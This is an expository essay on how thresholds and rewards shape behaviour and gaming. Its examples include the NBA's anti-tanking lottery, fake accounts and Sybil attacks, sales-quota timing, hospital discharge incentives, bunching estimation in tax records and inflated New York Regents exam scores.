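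On 28 May 2026 the league's owners voted 29–1 for the "3-2-1" lottery, which will run for three drafts from 2027. It covers 16 teams and decides the order of all 16 picks. The three worst teams receive two lottery balls each, and the next seven receive three each. The other balls go to teams that reach the play-in, a short knockout for the last playoff places. The teams that enter it ninth and tenth in each of the league's two conferences get two balls each, and the two losers of the games between seventh and eighth get one each. There are 37 balls, so three balls give an 8.1% chance of the first pick, two give 5.4% and one gives 2.7%.

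| Finish | Chance of first pick in 2026 | Lowest possible pick in 2026 | Chance of first pick from 2027 | Lowest possible pick from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 14.0% | 5th | 5.4% | 12th |
| Third-worst | 14.0% | 7th | 5.4% | 12th |
| Fourth-worst | 11.5% | 8th | 8.1% | 16th |
| Tenth-worst | 3.0% | 14th | 8.1% | 16th |

The guarantee is much weaker than before but still exists. CBS Sports' *NBA reportedly proposes new draft lottery system to address tanking* describes the floor at 12th as a trade-off for the lost ball. A team on the line between third- and fourth-worst can raise its chance of the first pick by half by winning its last game, but then risks falling as far as 16th. Most teams would presumably take the extra ball, since the biggest stars tend to go first. A team that mainly feared a very late pick might prefer to lose.

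Within each group, results no longer affect a team's lottery odds, so a team certain to finish in the bottom three gains nothing by losing more, and neither does a team certain to finish between fourth- and tenth-worst. *Reducing the Incentive to Tank* (2026) notes that under the old rules, a win could never improve a team's position in the lottery. A win can now do so by lifting a team out of the bottom three.

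A loss can still help a team near the upper line. A team that drops from tenth to eleventh in its conference misses the play-in but may move from two lottery balls to three. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects tanking to shift to such teams, which could compete for a play-in place but might choose to fall out of the race. That would mean giving up a real chance at the playoffs and the income and excitement they bring, so the temptation is probably greatest for teams that expect to lose in the play-in anyway.

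The reform also bars a team from having the first pick two years running or a top-five pick three years running. According to Hoops Rumors, the limit stays with a pick even after a trade. Utah picked fifth in 2025 and second in 2026, so its 2027 pick cannot land in the top five, even though Memphis, the only team to vote against the plan, now has a claim on it.

### Do teams lose on purpose?

It is easy to show that a team has an incentive to lose, but harder to establish that it is losing on purpose. A team out of contention may trade away its expensive veterans, rest injured players and give young ones experience, which can all be sensible decisions even though they lead to defeats.

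One way around the problem is to compare seasons with different draft rules. Taylor and Trogdon compared three NBA seasons in 2002 and found that teams were more likely to lose when the rules gave them a reason to, according to *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021). The study covered only three seasons, and other things may have changed between them. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) cites later work that also found responses to draft incentives, but warns that it is difficult to attribute a team's behaviour to a change in the lottery.

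Associated Press' *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery process* reported that a record five teams won fewer than 18% of their games after the mid-season All-Star break in 2025–26, the season before an unusually strong draft. These results look suspicious because widespread tanking would produce them, but they don't show what any particular team intended. There is more specific evidence about Utah, which the league fined $500,000 over the way it kept two of its best players out of the fourth quarter of two games, one of which Utah still won.

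It is too early to judge the new lottery. About two weeks into the 2026–27 season, five teams had one win and seven losses, and Sports Illustrated's *The NBA's New Anti-Tanking Rules, Explained* (2026) predicted that they would fight to stay out of the bottom three. But at least two of them, the Los Angeles Clippers and the Milwaukee Bucks, had already traded away their 2027 picks, so an extra lottery ball would help the teams that now hold those picks.

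### One person, many accounts

The NBA can enforce a limit on repeat winners because it knows its 30 teams. Many online services cannot tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. If each new account receives F and costs c to create, then someone who creates k accounts earns

k(F − c)

Suppose a shop gives every new customer a $10 voucher, and a fresh email address and phone number cost $1. One extra account earns the customer $9, and a hundred earn $900. As long as the voucher's value (F) is greater than the cost of an account (c), opening another account is profitable, however many the customer already has.

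Raising the cost of an account, c, above the guaranteed minimum, F, makes copies unprofitable, but an honest newcomer then loses money on the first account. A welcome payment can attract genuine newcomers and deter copies only if the second account costs much more than the first. Services therefore ask for something most people already have one of, such as a passport.

If the total payout is fixed, the number of copies has a limit. A cryptocurrency project might divide a fixed quantity of tokens equally among its users' accounts, in what is called an airdrop. Let the tokens be worth B in total, and let n honest users have one account each. Somebody who adds k accounts receives Bk/(n + k) and pays ck. The profit is highest at

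k = √(Bn/c) − n

Suppose $10,000 is split equally among all accounts, 100 honest users have one account each, and a fake account costs $1. An attacker profits most by creating 900 fake accounts, which cost $900 and collect $9,000. Each honest user then gets $10 instead of $100. Fake accounts stop being profitable only when each costs at least $100, the amount each honest user would have received without them.

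### Returning as a newcomer

New accounts can also erase a bad reputation. If a seller can abandon an account full of complaints and open another, the worst she can suffer is to be treated as a newcomer. How a community treats newcomers therefore sets a floor under everyone's reputation, and treating them more generously raises that floor for cheats as well.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999), published as a journal article in 2001, calculates the loss this causes. In the model, players from a large population play in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both earn 0. Everyone can see each account's full history, but not who controls it. Each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of new players arrive.

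Cooperation is easy to sustain if nobody can change accounts. Players cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, so players gain nothing by breaking the rules. This fails when new accounts are free, because a player can cheat, return under a new name and cheat again. Other players cooperate with each new account, so the cheater earns 2 a round while honest players earn 1.

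One way to restore cooperation is for everybody to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this deters cheating, but in a large population one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for everyone. A sturdier solution is to require newcomers to cooperate with established players, who are sometimes entitled to cheat them in return. This deters established players from cheating when they aren't entitled to, because anyone who does has to start again as a newcomer.

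The dues have to outweigh the one-off gain from cheating. With α at 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, established players need to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. Each time, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2. In a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen, the average payoff per round comes to

1 − α/(2 − α)

or about 0.95 when α is 0.1, compared with 1 under full cooperation. With α at 0.2 it falls to 0.89, because there are more newcomers to mistreat.

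Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Established players must expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or they would cheat and come back as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer some of the newcomers' payoff to established players. Starting newcomers with small stakes and raising them gradually wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers lose.

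Similar dues existed on the early internet. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear, but post goods to an established buyer straight away. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic*, the one without a reputation had to send first. Distrust also does harm that the model leaves out. A girl who said she was 15 and named Kim spent months deceiving an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. The group then started checking that members were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

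An entry fee could replace the dues. The fee itself wastes nothing, since the money only changes hands, but a given sum matters more to some people than to others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, the fee lowers a poor player's payoff by its full amount and a rich player's by a hundredth of it. If players stay for ten rounds on average, taking part is worth at most about 10 to each of them. The fee would have to be at least 100 to stop a rich player from cheating for an extra 1, and poor players would not join at that price.

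They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each community. A trusted intermediary would issue it without learning which identifier belongs to whom. They illustrate the method with an envelope. The applicant signs the outside with her real name and puts in a letter bearing her chosen pseudonym and a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. She can then show the signed letter to the community. Encryption can do the same electronically. An honest person can easily get a first identifier, but would have to use somebody else's real identity to get a second.

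### Why many identities are hard to stop

The scheme depends on an authority that can recognise a person who applies twice. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asks whether a network could manage without such an authority. He considers systems that spread files or calculations over many computers so that no single faulty machine can do much damage. That protection is lost if one machine can pose as many. He calls this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman said to have multiple personalities.

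Without an authority, the only direct way to show that two identities belong to different machines is to set them a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving a computational puzzle for each identity within a time limit. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with ten times that machine's resources can solve ten puzzles and present ten identities. The entry fee has much the same problem, with money in place of computing power.

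All the tests must also take place at once. If the network tests new identities one after another, a single ordinary machine can reuse its resources to pass each test and build up any number of identities. In the formula, c then falls to a small amount of computing time. Storage is a partial exception because the network can repeatedly request the data that each identity is supposed to store, but honest machines would have to devote most of their storage to the test.

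Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the network accepts anyone that five members vouch for. An attacker who gets five identities through the tests can use them to vouch for as many more as she likes.

These attacks matter most where a system relies on a minimum share of honest members. If a network can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty, and each attacker can present ten identities, the network can tolerate only about one attacker in every thirty participants.

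Douceur concludes that only a central authority can reliably keep identities distinct in a large network, though that authority may not be obvious. For example, the file-storage system CFS derived each computer's identity partly from its internet address, so it relied on the bodies that allocate addresses. Douceur warns that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, unrelated to file storage, would remove much of that protection.

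Counting fake accounts afterwards is similarly difficult. Accounts that receive money from the same source, or always act at the same moment, may well belong to one person, but they may also belong to a family or a firm. A careful attacker will also avoid such patterns. Any estimate of how much people collect through multiple accounts therefore depends on which patterns the investigator accepts as evidence of a single owner.

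## What does a threshold do to effort near it and far from it?

A threshold mostly affects people who expect to finish just short of it and may leave everyone else's effort unchanged, whereas a floor changes what people do when they expect a bad result.

Suppose a firm pays a bonus of 100 to every agent whose result reaches 80. Each agent knows what result she would get with ordinary effort, and raising it by d points costs her d². An agent at 75 needs 5 more points, which cost her 25, so she earns the bonus and comes out 75 ahead. An agent at 60 would have to spend 400 to earn 100 and doesn't try. An agent at 85 already has the bonus and gains nothing by doing more.

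An agent who starts at a score x below the threshold of 80 has a gap of g = 80 − x, which is worth closing if g² ≤ 100, so if g ≤ 10. Everyone who starts between 70 and 80, the response window, therefore moves to exactly 80, and nobody below 70 or above 80 changes anything. If the bonus is B and closing a gap of g costs kg², the window is √(B/k) points wide, so the firm has to quadruple the bonus to double the width.

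If the firm instead pays w per point, the agent gains wd − d² from d extra points, which is greatest at d = w/2 wherever she starts. The table compares the bonus with pay of 10 per point.

| Starting result | Cost of reaching 80 | Final result with the bonus | Final result at 10 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 400 | 60 | 65 |
| 69 | 121 | 69 | 74 |
| 70 | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| 75 | 25 | 80 | 80 |
| 79 | 1 | 80 | 84 |
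| 80 | 0 | 80 | 85 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 95 |

The bonus is a wasteful way to raise the total. If 1,000 agents start evenly spread between 0 and 100, it raises the scores of 100 of them by 5 points on average, which adds 500 points at an effort cost of about 3,330. Paying 1 a point would also add 500 points, half a point from each agent, at an effort cost of 250. The effort cost of the bonus is higher because a few agents make large gains, and each further point is harder than the last. But the firm would pay out about 50,500 at 1 a point, mostly for points the agents would have scored anyway, compared with 30,000 in bonuses. It could recover the difference by cutting salaries, if limited liability allows it.

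Because of the bonus, nobody finishes between 70 and 80, and many finish at exactly 80. Economists call this bunching, and investigators look for it when they suspect gaming.

### Luck and deadlines

Few agents can predict their results so precisely. Suppose agents choose their effort first, and luck then adds or subtracts up to 10 points, with every amount equally likely. For an agent whose bonus is in doubt, each extra point raises her chance of getting it by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 to her. She stops after 2.5 points, because the effort of earning more would outweigh that gain.

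Everyone who starts between about 69 and 87 now adds 2.5 points, and those who start slightly higher add just enough to guarantee the bonus. Luck therefore widens the range of starting scores at which people make an effort, and makes that effort less intense. It also gives people who start above the threshold a reason to work, since they could still fall below it.

As a deadline approaches, luck can change the result less, so effort makes a difference over a narrower range of scores. Suppose a salesperson can make at most one sale a month and needs two in three months to earn a bonus. In the third month, the bonus gives her a strong reason to work hard if she has made one sale, but little reason if she has made none or has already made both.

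### When lying is cheaper than improving

Now suppose luck plays no part, but an agent can invent points at a cost of 4 each, which might stand for the risk of being caught. Her first real point costs 1, her second costs 3, and her third would cost 5, so she earns two points honestly and invents the rest. Closing a gap of g points now costs 4 + 4(g − 2), which is at most 100 for any gap up to 26.

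Agents scoring as low as 54 now respond to the threshold. An agent at 70, who would have improved by 10 points if she couldn't lie, improves by 2 and fakes the other 8. Real improvement among the 1,000 agents still totals 500 points because more agents improve a little, but the firm pays 460 bonuses instead of 300.

The pattern changes if small and large lies carry the same penalty. If that penalty is 30, agents within about 5 points of the threshold do the work and everyone further away lies, including an agent at 0. False reports cluster among agents just below a threshold only if bigger lies carry bigger penalties, perhaps because they are easier to detect or harder to justify to oneself.

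### Dividing effort among many cases

So far each agent has had only her own result to raise, but a teacher has to divide limited hours among a whole class. Suppose she has 12 spare hours and six pupils on course for marks of 90, 79, 77, 74, 70 and 50. Each hour raises one pupil's mark by a point. The pass mark is 80, and the school's rating depends on how many pupils pass.

If she gives each pupil two hours, only the pupil at 79 reaches 80, and two pass in all. She gets more passes by starting with the pupil who needs the least help and working down. Spending one hour on the pupil at 79, three on the pupil at 77 and six on the pupil at 74 brings the total to four. The two hours left over aren't enough to bring anyone else up to 80.

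This is triage, a term borrowed from the sorting of wounded soldiers by how much treatment would help them. It does more harm than the individual bonus, which left agents outside the window no worse off, because the teacher takes the extra time for pupils near the line from other pupils. The class gains 12 points if she uses all her time, whichever pupils she helps, so she would have no reason to favour anyone if the school were judged on its average mark.

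Who benefits depends on where the pass mark is set. If it were 60, the pupil at 50 would be the only one worth helping and would get ten of the twelve hours.

### Pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, an American law that took effect in schools in 2002, judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a "proficient" score. Chicago had introduced a similar scheme in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, examined how pupils at different starting levels fared after each reform. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed.

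Triage would produce this pattern, but so would a new way of teaching that suited average pupils. Neal and Schanzenbach had some way to tell them apart, because the standard for proficiency was stricter in some grades and years than in others. Their results suggest that teachers shifted their attention as the standard changed, which is hard to explain by the new teaching alone.

Booher-Jennings (2005), in *Below the bubble*, studied an urban elementary school in Texas and found teachers diverting resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they believed to be close to passing the state test. They also favoured "accountable" pupils, whose scores counted towards the school's rating, and tried to remove others from the count by referring them for special education. In the example above, such a referral would raise the school's pass rate without using any teaching hours. Booher-Jennings attributes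 the teachers' cooperation partly to the district equating good teaching with high scores, which changed how they saw themselves and one another. Her account shows in detail how teachers practised triage, which test scores can't show, but it covers only one school.

Other researchers have found less evidence of it. Matthew Springer (2008) found that pupils below the proficient level made larger gains than expected in schools threatened with sanctions, and that high-performing pupils did not do worse as a result. Schools under pressure may have added hours or used existing ones better, which would have let some pupils gain without others losing. Where the standard is low, the pupils just below it are among the weakest in the school, so triage would look like help for those who need it most. Results may therefore differ between states even if teachers respond in the same way.

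### Closing a sale in the right quarter

If many salespeople bring orders forward to meet their annual quotas, their companies' revenue should peak at the end of each financial year and dip at the start of the next. Financial years end in different months at different companies, so researchers can separate this effect from Christmas and other seasonal patterns. Oyer found this peak and dip among manufacturers in *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, an early version of a study published in 1998. In many industries prices also fell towards the end of the financial year, but not by enough to explain the whole rise in revenue.

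Company sales totals are an imperfect guide to what individual salespeople do. Orders that some salespeople bring forward offset orders that others hold back. A burst of real effort before the deadline can also look much like a shift in when orders are booked.

Monthly records for 2,570 salespeople at a large American maker of office equipment suggest that people can respond to a threshold mainly by working harder, rather than by changing the timing of sales. The salespeople earned bonuses for meeting quarterly and annual quotas. Those within reach of the annual quota sold more in the last month of the year, while those far below it did not. If they had merely brought orders forward, sales would have dipped the next month, but there was no clear dip, and moved orders seem to account for only about a tenth of the year-end rise. Customers may have had budget deadlines, which would have left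 salespeople little say over dates.

Customers are more flexible if they get something in return. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading business software vendor whose salespeople could offer discounts. Their commission rate rose with the amount sold in a quarter, with no single jump in pay. *REPOST: Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives a typical scale, from 2% for sales of $100,000 to 25% for sales of $8 million.

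A simpler scale shows why this encourages discounts. Suppose a salesperson earns 5% on the first $500,000 she sells in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. Two deals of $500,000 earn her $50,000 if they close in different quarters and $75,000 if they close in the same one. If she persuades the second customer to sign early by taking 10% off the price, she still earns $70,000. The company receives $50,000 less from the customer and pays her $20,000 more in commission.

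*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes Larkin's study of nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, and the average discount was over 30%. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much the salesperson's commission would have changed if the deal had closed a quarter earlier or later. Prices were significantly lower in quarters when the salesperson had a financial reason to close. He estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

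One of Kwak's readers, with 25 years in the industry, blamed executives instead. In his experience, they press for sales at the end of each quarter, and salespeople can't give discounts of 30% without their approval. That could well explain a general rise in discounts at quarter-end, but it explains Larkin's main result less convincingly, because that result depends on how much each salesperson stood to gain from the timing of each deal.

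Sales managers have quotas too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study how they treated their weakest salespeople. A manager close to her own quota has reason to keep a poor performer, because she would lose that person's sales while the post was empty. She may also lower that person's quota, presumably because someone who sees no chance of a bonus stops trying. Benson estimates that managers' interest in their own quotas explains 13–15% of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

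Larkin's 6–8% measures the cost of mispricing and leaves out any extra sales that the commissions encouraged. Freeman, Huang and Li's *Nonlinear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits* considers both costs and gains at a Chinese insurance company that raised its agents' sales targets and the rewards for meeting them. The new scheme led to bunching and other gaming, but the gain in productivity was far larger than the cost. A firm could therefore see clear evidence of gaming in its sales records and still be better off with the threshold.

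### Waiting for the full payment

A hospital can bring a patient up to a threshold by keeping her in bed. Long-term care hospitals in the United States treat seriously ill people who need weeks of further care after leaving an ordinary hospital. Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most of their patients, did not want to pay their high fees for people who needed only a short stay. After a reform in 2002, it paid them by the day up to a threshold, then a large lump sum, and nothing for any day after that. The threshold for each diagnosis, known in the industry as the "magic day", was five-sixths of the average stay (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long stays).

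Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, put the daily payment at about $1,300 and the jump at about $13,500 on average. The share of stays ending in discharge rose from 2% to 9% on the day of the jump. Eliason, Grieco and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Patient Discharge*, found that hospitals discharged 25.7% of patients in the three days after the threshold, compared with 6.8% in the three days before.

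Because Medicare based the threshold on typical stays, some patients might have recovered at about that time anyway. Eliason and colleagues tested this with patients who had spent more than 96 hours on a ventilator. In 2002, before the lump sum took effect, there was no visible spike in discharges. In 2004, when the threshold was day 30, discharges rose from 2.1% of patients on day 29 to 4.6% on day 30. By 2013 Medicare had moved the threshold to day 27. The spike had moved with it and was larger, with discharges rising from 1.4% on day 26 to 10.2% on day 27.

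For the same diagnosis, they also compared types of discharge and types of hospital.

| Group, 2004–2013 | Discharges on the threshold day for each one on the day before |
|---|---|
| Patients who went home | 6.1 |
| Patients who died | 1.0 |
| Non-profit hospitals | 4.6 |
| For-profit hospitals | 9.2 |
| Hospitals before one of the two largest chains bought them | 8.7 |
| The same hospitals afterwards | 15.1 |

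Hospitals have the most control over when patients go home and almost none over when they die, and deaths did not rise on the threshold day. The change after a takeover also suggests that the owner's decisions matter, since the hospital stayed in the same place and only its owner changed.

Between 2005 and 2010, Medicare paid an average of $47,538 for a ventilator patient who moved to a nursing facility the day before the threshold, and $78,530 for one who reached it. Eliason and colleagues estimate that reaching the threshold turned the hospital's loss of about $1,400 into a profit of about $28,300. Daily payments roughly covered the cost of care up to that point, so waiting cost the hospital very little, and the threshold could affect discharges over a wide range of days. The researchers estimate that without a financial reason to reach the threshold, patients would leave about a week earlier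 on average. Past the threshold, each further day reduced the hospital's profit, which was gone by about day 45.

The spike therefore probably includes both patients the hospital kept after they were well enough to leave and patients who might have benefited from a longer stay but whom the hospital had no financial reason to keep. Eliason and colleagues cite a federal inspector's finding that a case manager at a Kansas hospital refused to discharge a patient whose doctor and family wanted her to leave. The hospital had calculated that it would lose $3,853.52 by discharging her that day.

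It is less clear how much this harmed patients. Einav and colleagues found that people discharged at the threshold were healthier than those who left earlier, which suggests that many could have left sooner. They found no compelling evidence that the timing affected death rates. About 30% of these patients die within 90 days of admission, so a large effect would probably have shown up. But death rates don't measure infections caught during an unnecessary week in hospital, or the distress of being kept there.

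Einav and colleagues simulated payment schemes without the jump and found one that would cut Medicare's spending on these patients by 4.5% while raising hospitals' profits by 5.1%. But when Eliason and colleagues simulated paying hospitals their costs plus 5%, the spike disappeared and patients stayed even longer than under the threshold, because every extra day earned a profit. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, revised the payment for short stays from the 2018 financial year (CMS, 2017). The new daily rate rises gradually and is meant to remove the incentive to delay discharge, according to the hospitals' trade association (AHA, 2017).

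### Goals without money

Hospitals and salespeople are paid for crossing a line, so their behaviour can't show whether people also care about reaching a goal for its own sake. In the model at the start of this section, a goal with no bonus has no effect. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma tested this in a laboratory in 2004. Participants made words from a set of letters and then scored their own work, so they could overstate it. The researchers asked some of them to do their best, gave others a specific target, and gave a third group the same kind of target with a payment for reaching it.

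People who missed a target were more likely to overstate their results than people told to do their best, even when no money was involved. A goal on its own seems to work like a small bonus, perhaps because missing it feels like failure. Overstatement was particularly common among people who fell just short.

The last finding has two possible explanations. A near miss may be especially frustrating, or people may find a small lie easier to tell than a big one. Either would concentrate false reports among people who fell just short of the line, as in the version of the model where bigger lies are less attractive. To separate the two, an experiment would have to vary the size of the lie needed while keeping the distance from the goal fixed.

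Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010) used a similar word game to compare ways of paying people. They paid some participants for reaching a target, some for each word, and some according to how they ranked against others. The three groups were about equally productive, but the group with a target cheated significantly more. Participants in all three groups could earn more by lying, so the difference seems to come from the threshold and not just from the money.

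*Managing in the new normal*, a more recent experiment on remote work, found that neither the type of goal-setting nor the style of leadership made a significant difference to how dishonest participants were, though they lied more in the second of two work sessions than in the first. The experiment did not repeat the 2004 one, and its tasks may not have produced the same near misses. Still, its results suggest that setting a goal does not always make people lie, and that dishonesty can rise over the course of a job for reasons unrelated to the target.

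## How can gaming be told from honest effort in the records?

An economist studying tax returns or exam marks usually sees only the final numbers, whereas an experimenter can check a participant's list of words for lies. If people respond to a threshold, the numbers should show bunching, with too many cases on the rewarded side and too few on the other. Bunching estimation measures this surplus and shortfall by comparing the records with an estimate of how they would look without the threshold. The method comes from research on taxes, and economists now also apply it to education, regulation and welfare programmes, according to Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016).

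### Counting the missing cases

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 80. An economist first counts the pupils at each mark, then chooses a window that covers every mark where the threshold might have changed the count, here 76 to 80. The economist then fits a smooth curve to the counts outside the window, extends it across the window, and compares it with the actual counts there. In this example, the curve is a straight line that falls by two pupils per mark.

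| Mark | Pupils | Smooth curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| 75 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 76 | 92 | 108 | −16 |
| 77 | 80 | 106 | −26 |
| 78 | 62 | 104 | −42 |
| 79 | 46 | 102 | −56 |
| 80 | 240 | 100 | +140 |
| 81 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 82 | 96 | 96 | 0 |

The curve predicts 420 pupils between 76 and 79, but 140 of them are missing, and there are 140 extra at 80. So a third of the pupils expected in that range seem to have reached 80 because of the threshold. More than half of the pupils expected at 79 are missing, but only 15% of those expected at 76, which makes sense if a bigger gap is harder to close.

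In real records the surplus often spreads over several marks, so the researcher has to decide how wide to make the window. The World Bank's beginner's guide, *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, sets out two assumptions behind the method. The first is that people cross the threshold in only one direction and don't move far. The second, which may be harder to justify, is that the distribution would run smoothly through the threshold if nobody responded to it.

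Researchers usually repeat the calculation with other windows and curves to see whether the answer changes. A change in the threshold gives better evidence, because a natural hump in the data would stay where it was. The spike in discharges from long-term care hospitals, for example, moved with Medicare's payment threshold.

### Round numbers

Some distributions have spikes that rewards don't explain. In 2017 Eric Allen and colleagues published a study of nearly ten million marathon finishing times, which cluster just under round numbers such as four hours. Most runners get no reward for finishing in 3:59 instead of 4:01. The clusters seem to come partly from how runners plan their races and partly from extra effort near the end, so they reflect real performance.

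In tax records, round numbers are often a sign of poor bookkeeping. Waseem found in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* that about 60% of self-employed people in Pakistan reported their income in even thousands of rupees, compared with 8% of wage earners. Pakistan's tax thresholds were also round numbers, so a simple count of reports at the thresholds would have treated careless rounding as a response to tax.

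One solution is to compare the threshold with equally round incomes where the tax doesn't change. If there are 600 more people at the threshold than the curve predicts, and 200 more at similar round incomes elsewhere, the tax probably accounts for only about 400 of the 600. Waseem's version of this comparison allows for some numbers being rounder than others, and for people who round their monthly income and multiply by twelve.

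Rounding can put people on the wrong side of a threshold. Pakistan taxed people at the higher rates for the self-employed if at least half of their income came from self-employment. Many kept the share below half, but others clustered at exactly 50%, where the higher rates applied. Waseem suggests that these people either didn't know how their income divided and so reported two equal amounts, or wrongly thought the lower rates applied at 50%.

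### Kinks, notches and people who don't respond

Economists call a threshold a kink if crossing it changes the rate of tax or reward only on the amount beyond it, and a notch if crossing it makes the total tax or reward jump. A floor creates a kink, and a pass mark or a fixed bonus creates a notch.

Suppose a country taxes income at 10% up to 500,000 rupees. The tax has a kink if a 12.5% rate applies only to income above 500,000, and a notch if that rate applies to the whole income of anyone who earns more than 500,000. With the notch, somebody earning 500,000 rupees keeps 450,000, while somebody earning one rupee more keeps about 437,500 and would have to earn about 514,286 to keep 450,000.

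Nobody who understands the tax and can control their income should report an amount between 500,000 and 514,286. They could work less and have more money left by earning exactly 500,000. This range is called the dominated region. If the notch is at income z and the tax rate rises there from t to t + Δt, the region's width is

Δt·z / (1 − t − Δt)

or 12,500/0.875 in the example, which is about 14,286.

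Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem used the dominated region to measure how many people fail to respond. Their 2013 study covers about four million Pakistani income tax returns from 2006 to 2009. At 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees. Taxpayers bunched sharply below every notch, but at the four notches studied most closely, the dominated regions still contained between 51% and 86% of the self-employed people the curve predicted. Among wage earners, the share was as high as 90%.

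If 80% of people stay where they lose money, only a fifth have responded, so bunching would be about five times larger if everyone could and did respond. By this reasoning, Waseem estimates that bunching among wage earners would have been ten times larger. Many wage earners have contracts that fix their pay and hours. Ignorance also seems to matter. Between 15% and 30% of self-employed people in dominated regions filed returns on which the tax didn't match the income, compared with 5–10% of those just below a notch.

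A small spike is weak evidence that people don't care about a reward, because they may not have understood the rule or found a way to use it yet. In one group of about 30,000 self-employed people who filed every year, the share reporting incomes just below a notch rose from 25% in 2006 to 32% in 2009.

### What did people do to cross the line?

Bunching shows that people responded to a threshold, but the counts alone don't show how. The table of exam marks would look the same whether pupils had studied harder or teachers had marked generously. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs to know what each person could control, or to find a threshold that rewards only one kind of response.

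Pakistan's corporate tax has a threshold of the latter kind. Companies pay the larger of a tax on profit and a small tax on turnover. In several of the years studied, the usual rates were 35% of profit and 0.5% of turnover. A company with a turnover of 100 million rupees therefore owed at least 500,000, which is also the tax on a profit of about 1.43 million. If its true profit was 5 million, every 100 rupees of invented costs saved it 35 rupees until its reported profit fell to 1.43 million, and nothing after that.

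Moving from the tax on profit to the tax on turnover removes the reward for inventing costs but barely affects the reward for producing more. The large cluster of companies reporting profits at the threshold between the two taxes, 1.43% of turnover, must therefore come mainly from how they report. Some newer, smaller companies paid only 20% on profit, which put their threshold at 2.5% of turnover, so Waseem could check that the clustering depended on the tax.

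Many of these companies would have reported even lower profits without the turnover tax, because inventing more costs would still have saved them money. The threshold therefore did not cause their cheating. *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015), the published version of this work, estimates that turnover taxes reduce evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

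### Exam scores that teachers raised

New York's Regents exams gave researchers unusually good evidence of who was changing the results. To graduate, secondary-school pupils needed at least 55 or 65 points out of 100 in each of five core subjects, depending on the diploma and the year they started. Teachers at their own schools marked the papers. In maths and science, the rules required a second marking for scores of 60–64, and head teachers could order one for scores of 50–54.

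In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues used these rules to set their window instead of judging it by eye. They examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They estimated that teachers had inflated about 6% of all scores and 44% of those in the range around the two cutoffs.

Pupils could hardly have produced this pattern themselves. Only the markers had the charts that converted raw points into final scores, so a pupil could not aim for exactly 65. Younger pupils in the city also took important tests with cutoffs, but the state marked those centrally, and the distribution of their scores was smooth around the cutoffs.

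In maths and science, nearly all the surplus scores were at exactly the cutoffs, 55 and 65. In English, where one more essay point usually added about four points to the final score, the surplus spread over a few points above each cutoff. Second marking might have produced some of this bunching by correcting honest mistakes, but such corrections would also have lowered some scores and raised others well past the cutoff.

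In 2011, after newspapers reported the pattern, the state told schools to stop marking papers a second time. The city then tried central marking at some schools in 2012 and extended it to all schools in 2013. The table gives the estimated share of June exams near the 65 cutoff that teachers inflated.

| Year | Rule | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Second marking allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
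| 2011 | Second marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking in trial schools | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | about 0% | about 0% |

The 0.4% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ban removed most of the inflation and central marking removed the rest, but these figures don't show whether central marking alone would have been enough.

The evidence that teachers inflated scores is stronger than the evidence of why they did it. They don't seem to have been protecting their schools' ratings, because inflation was more common before the rating systems existed (60% of exams in range) than afterwards (42%). Schools that had missed their federal targets inflated at almost the same rate as schools that had met them (44.1% and 43.8%). In an experiment that paid some schools for better results, those schools inflated slightly less than the others. Dee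 and colleagues conclude that teachers probably wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. They reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other motives, and their data didn't identify the individual markers.

When teachers inflated a pupil's score, they raised the pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. Dee and colleagues think that some pupils who would otherwise have retaken the exam missed the chance to learn the basics properly. After the reforms, most of the pupils who failed because teachers no longer raised their scores retook the exam and passed within two years.

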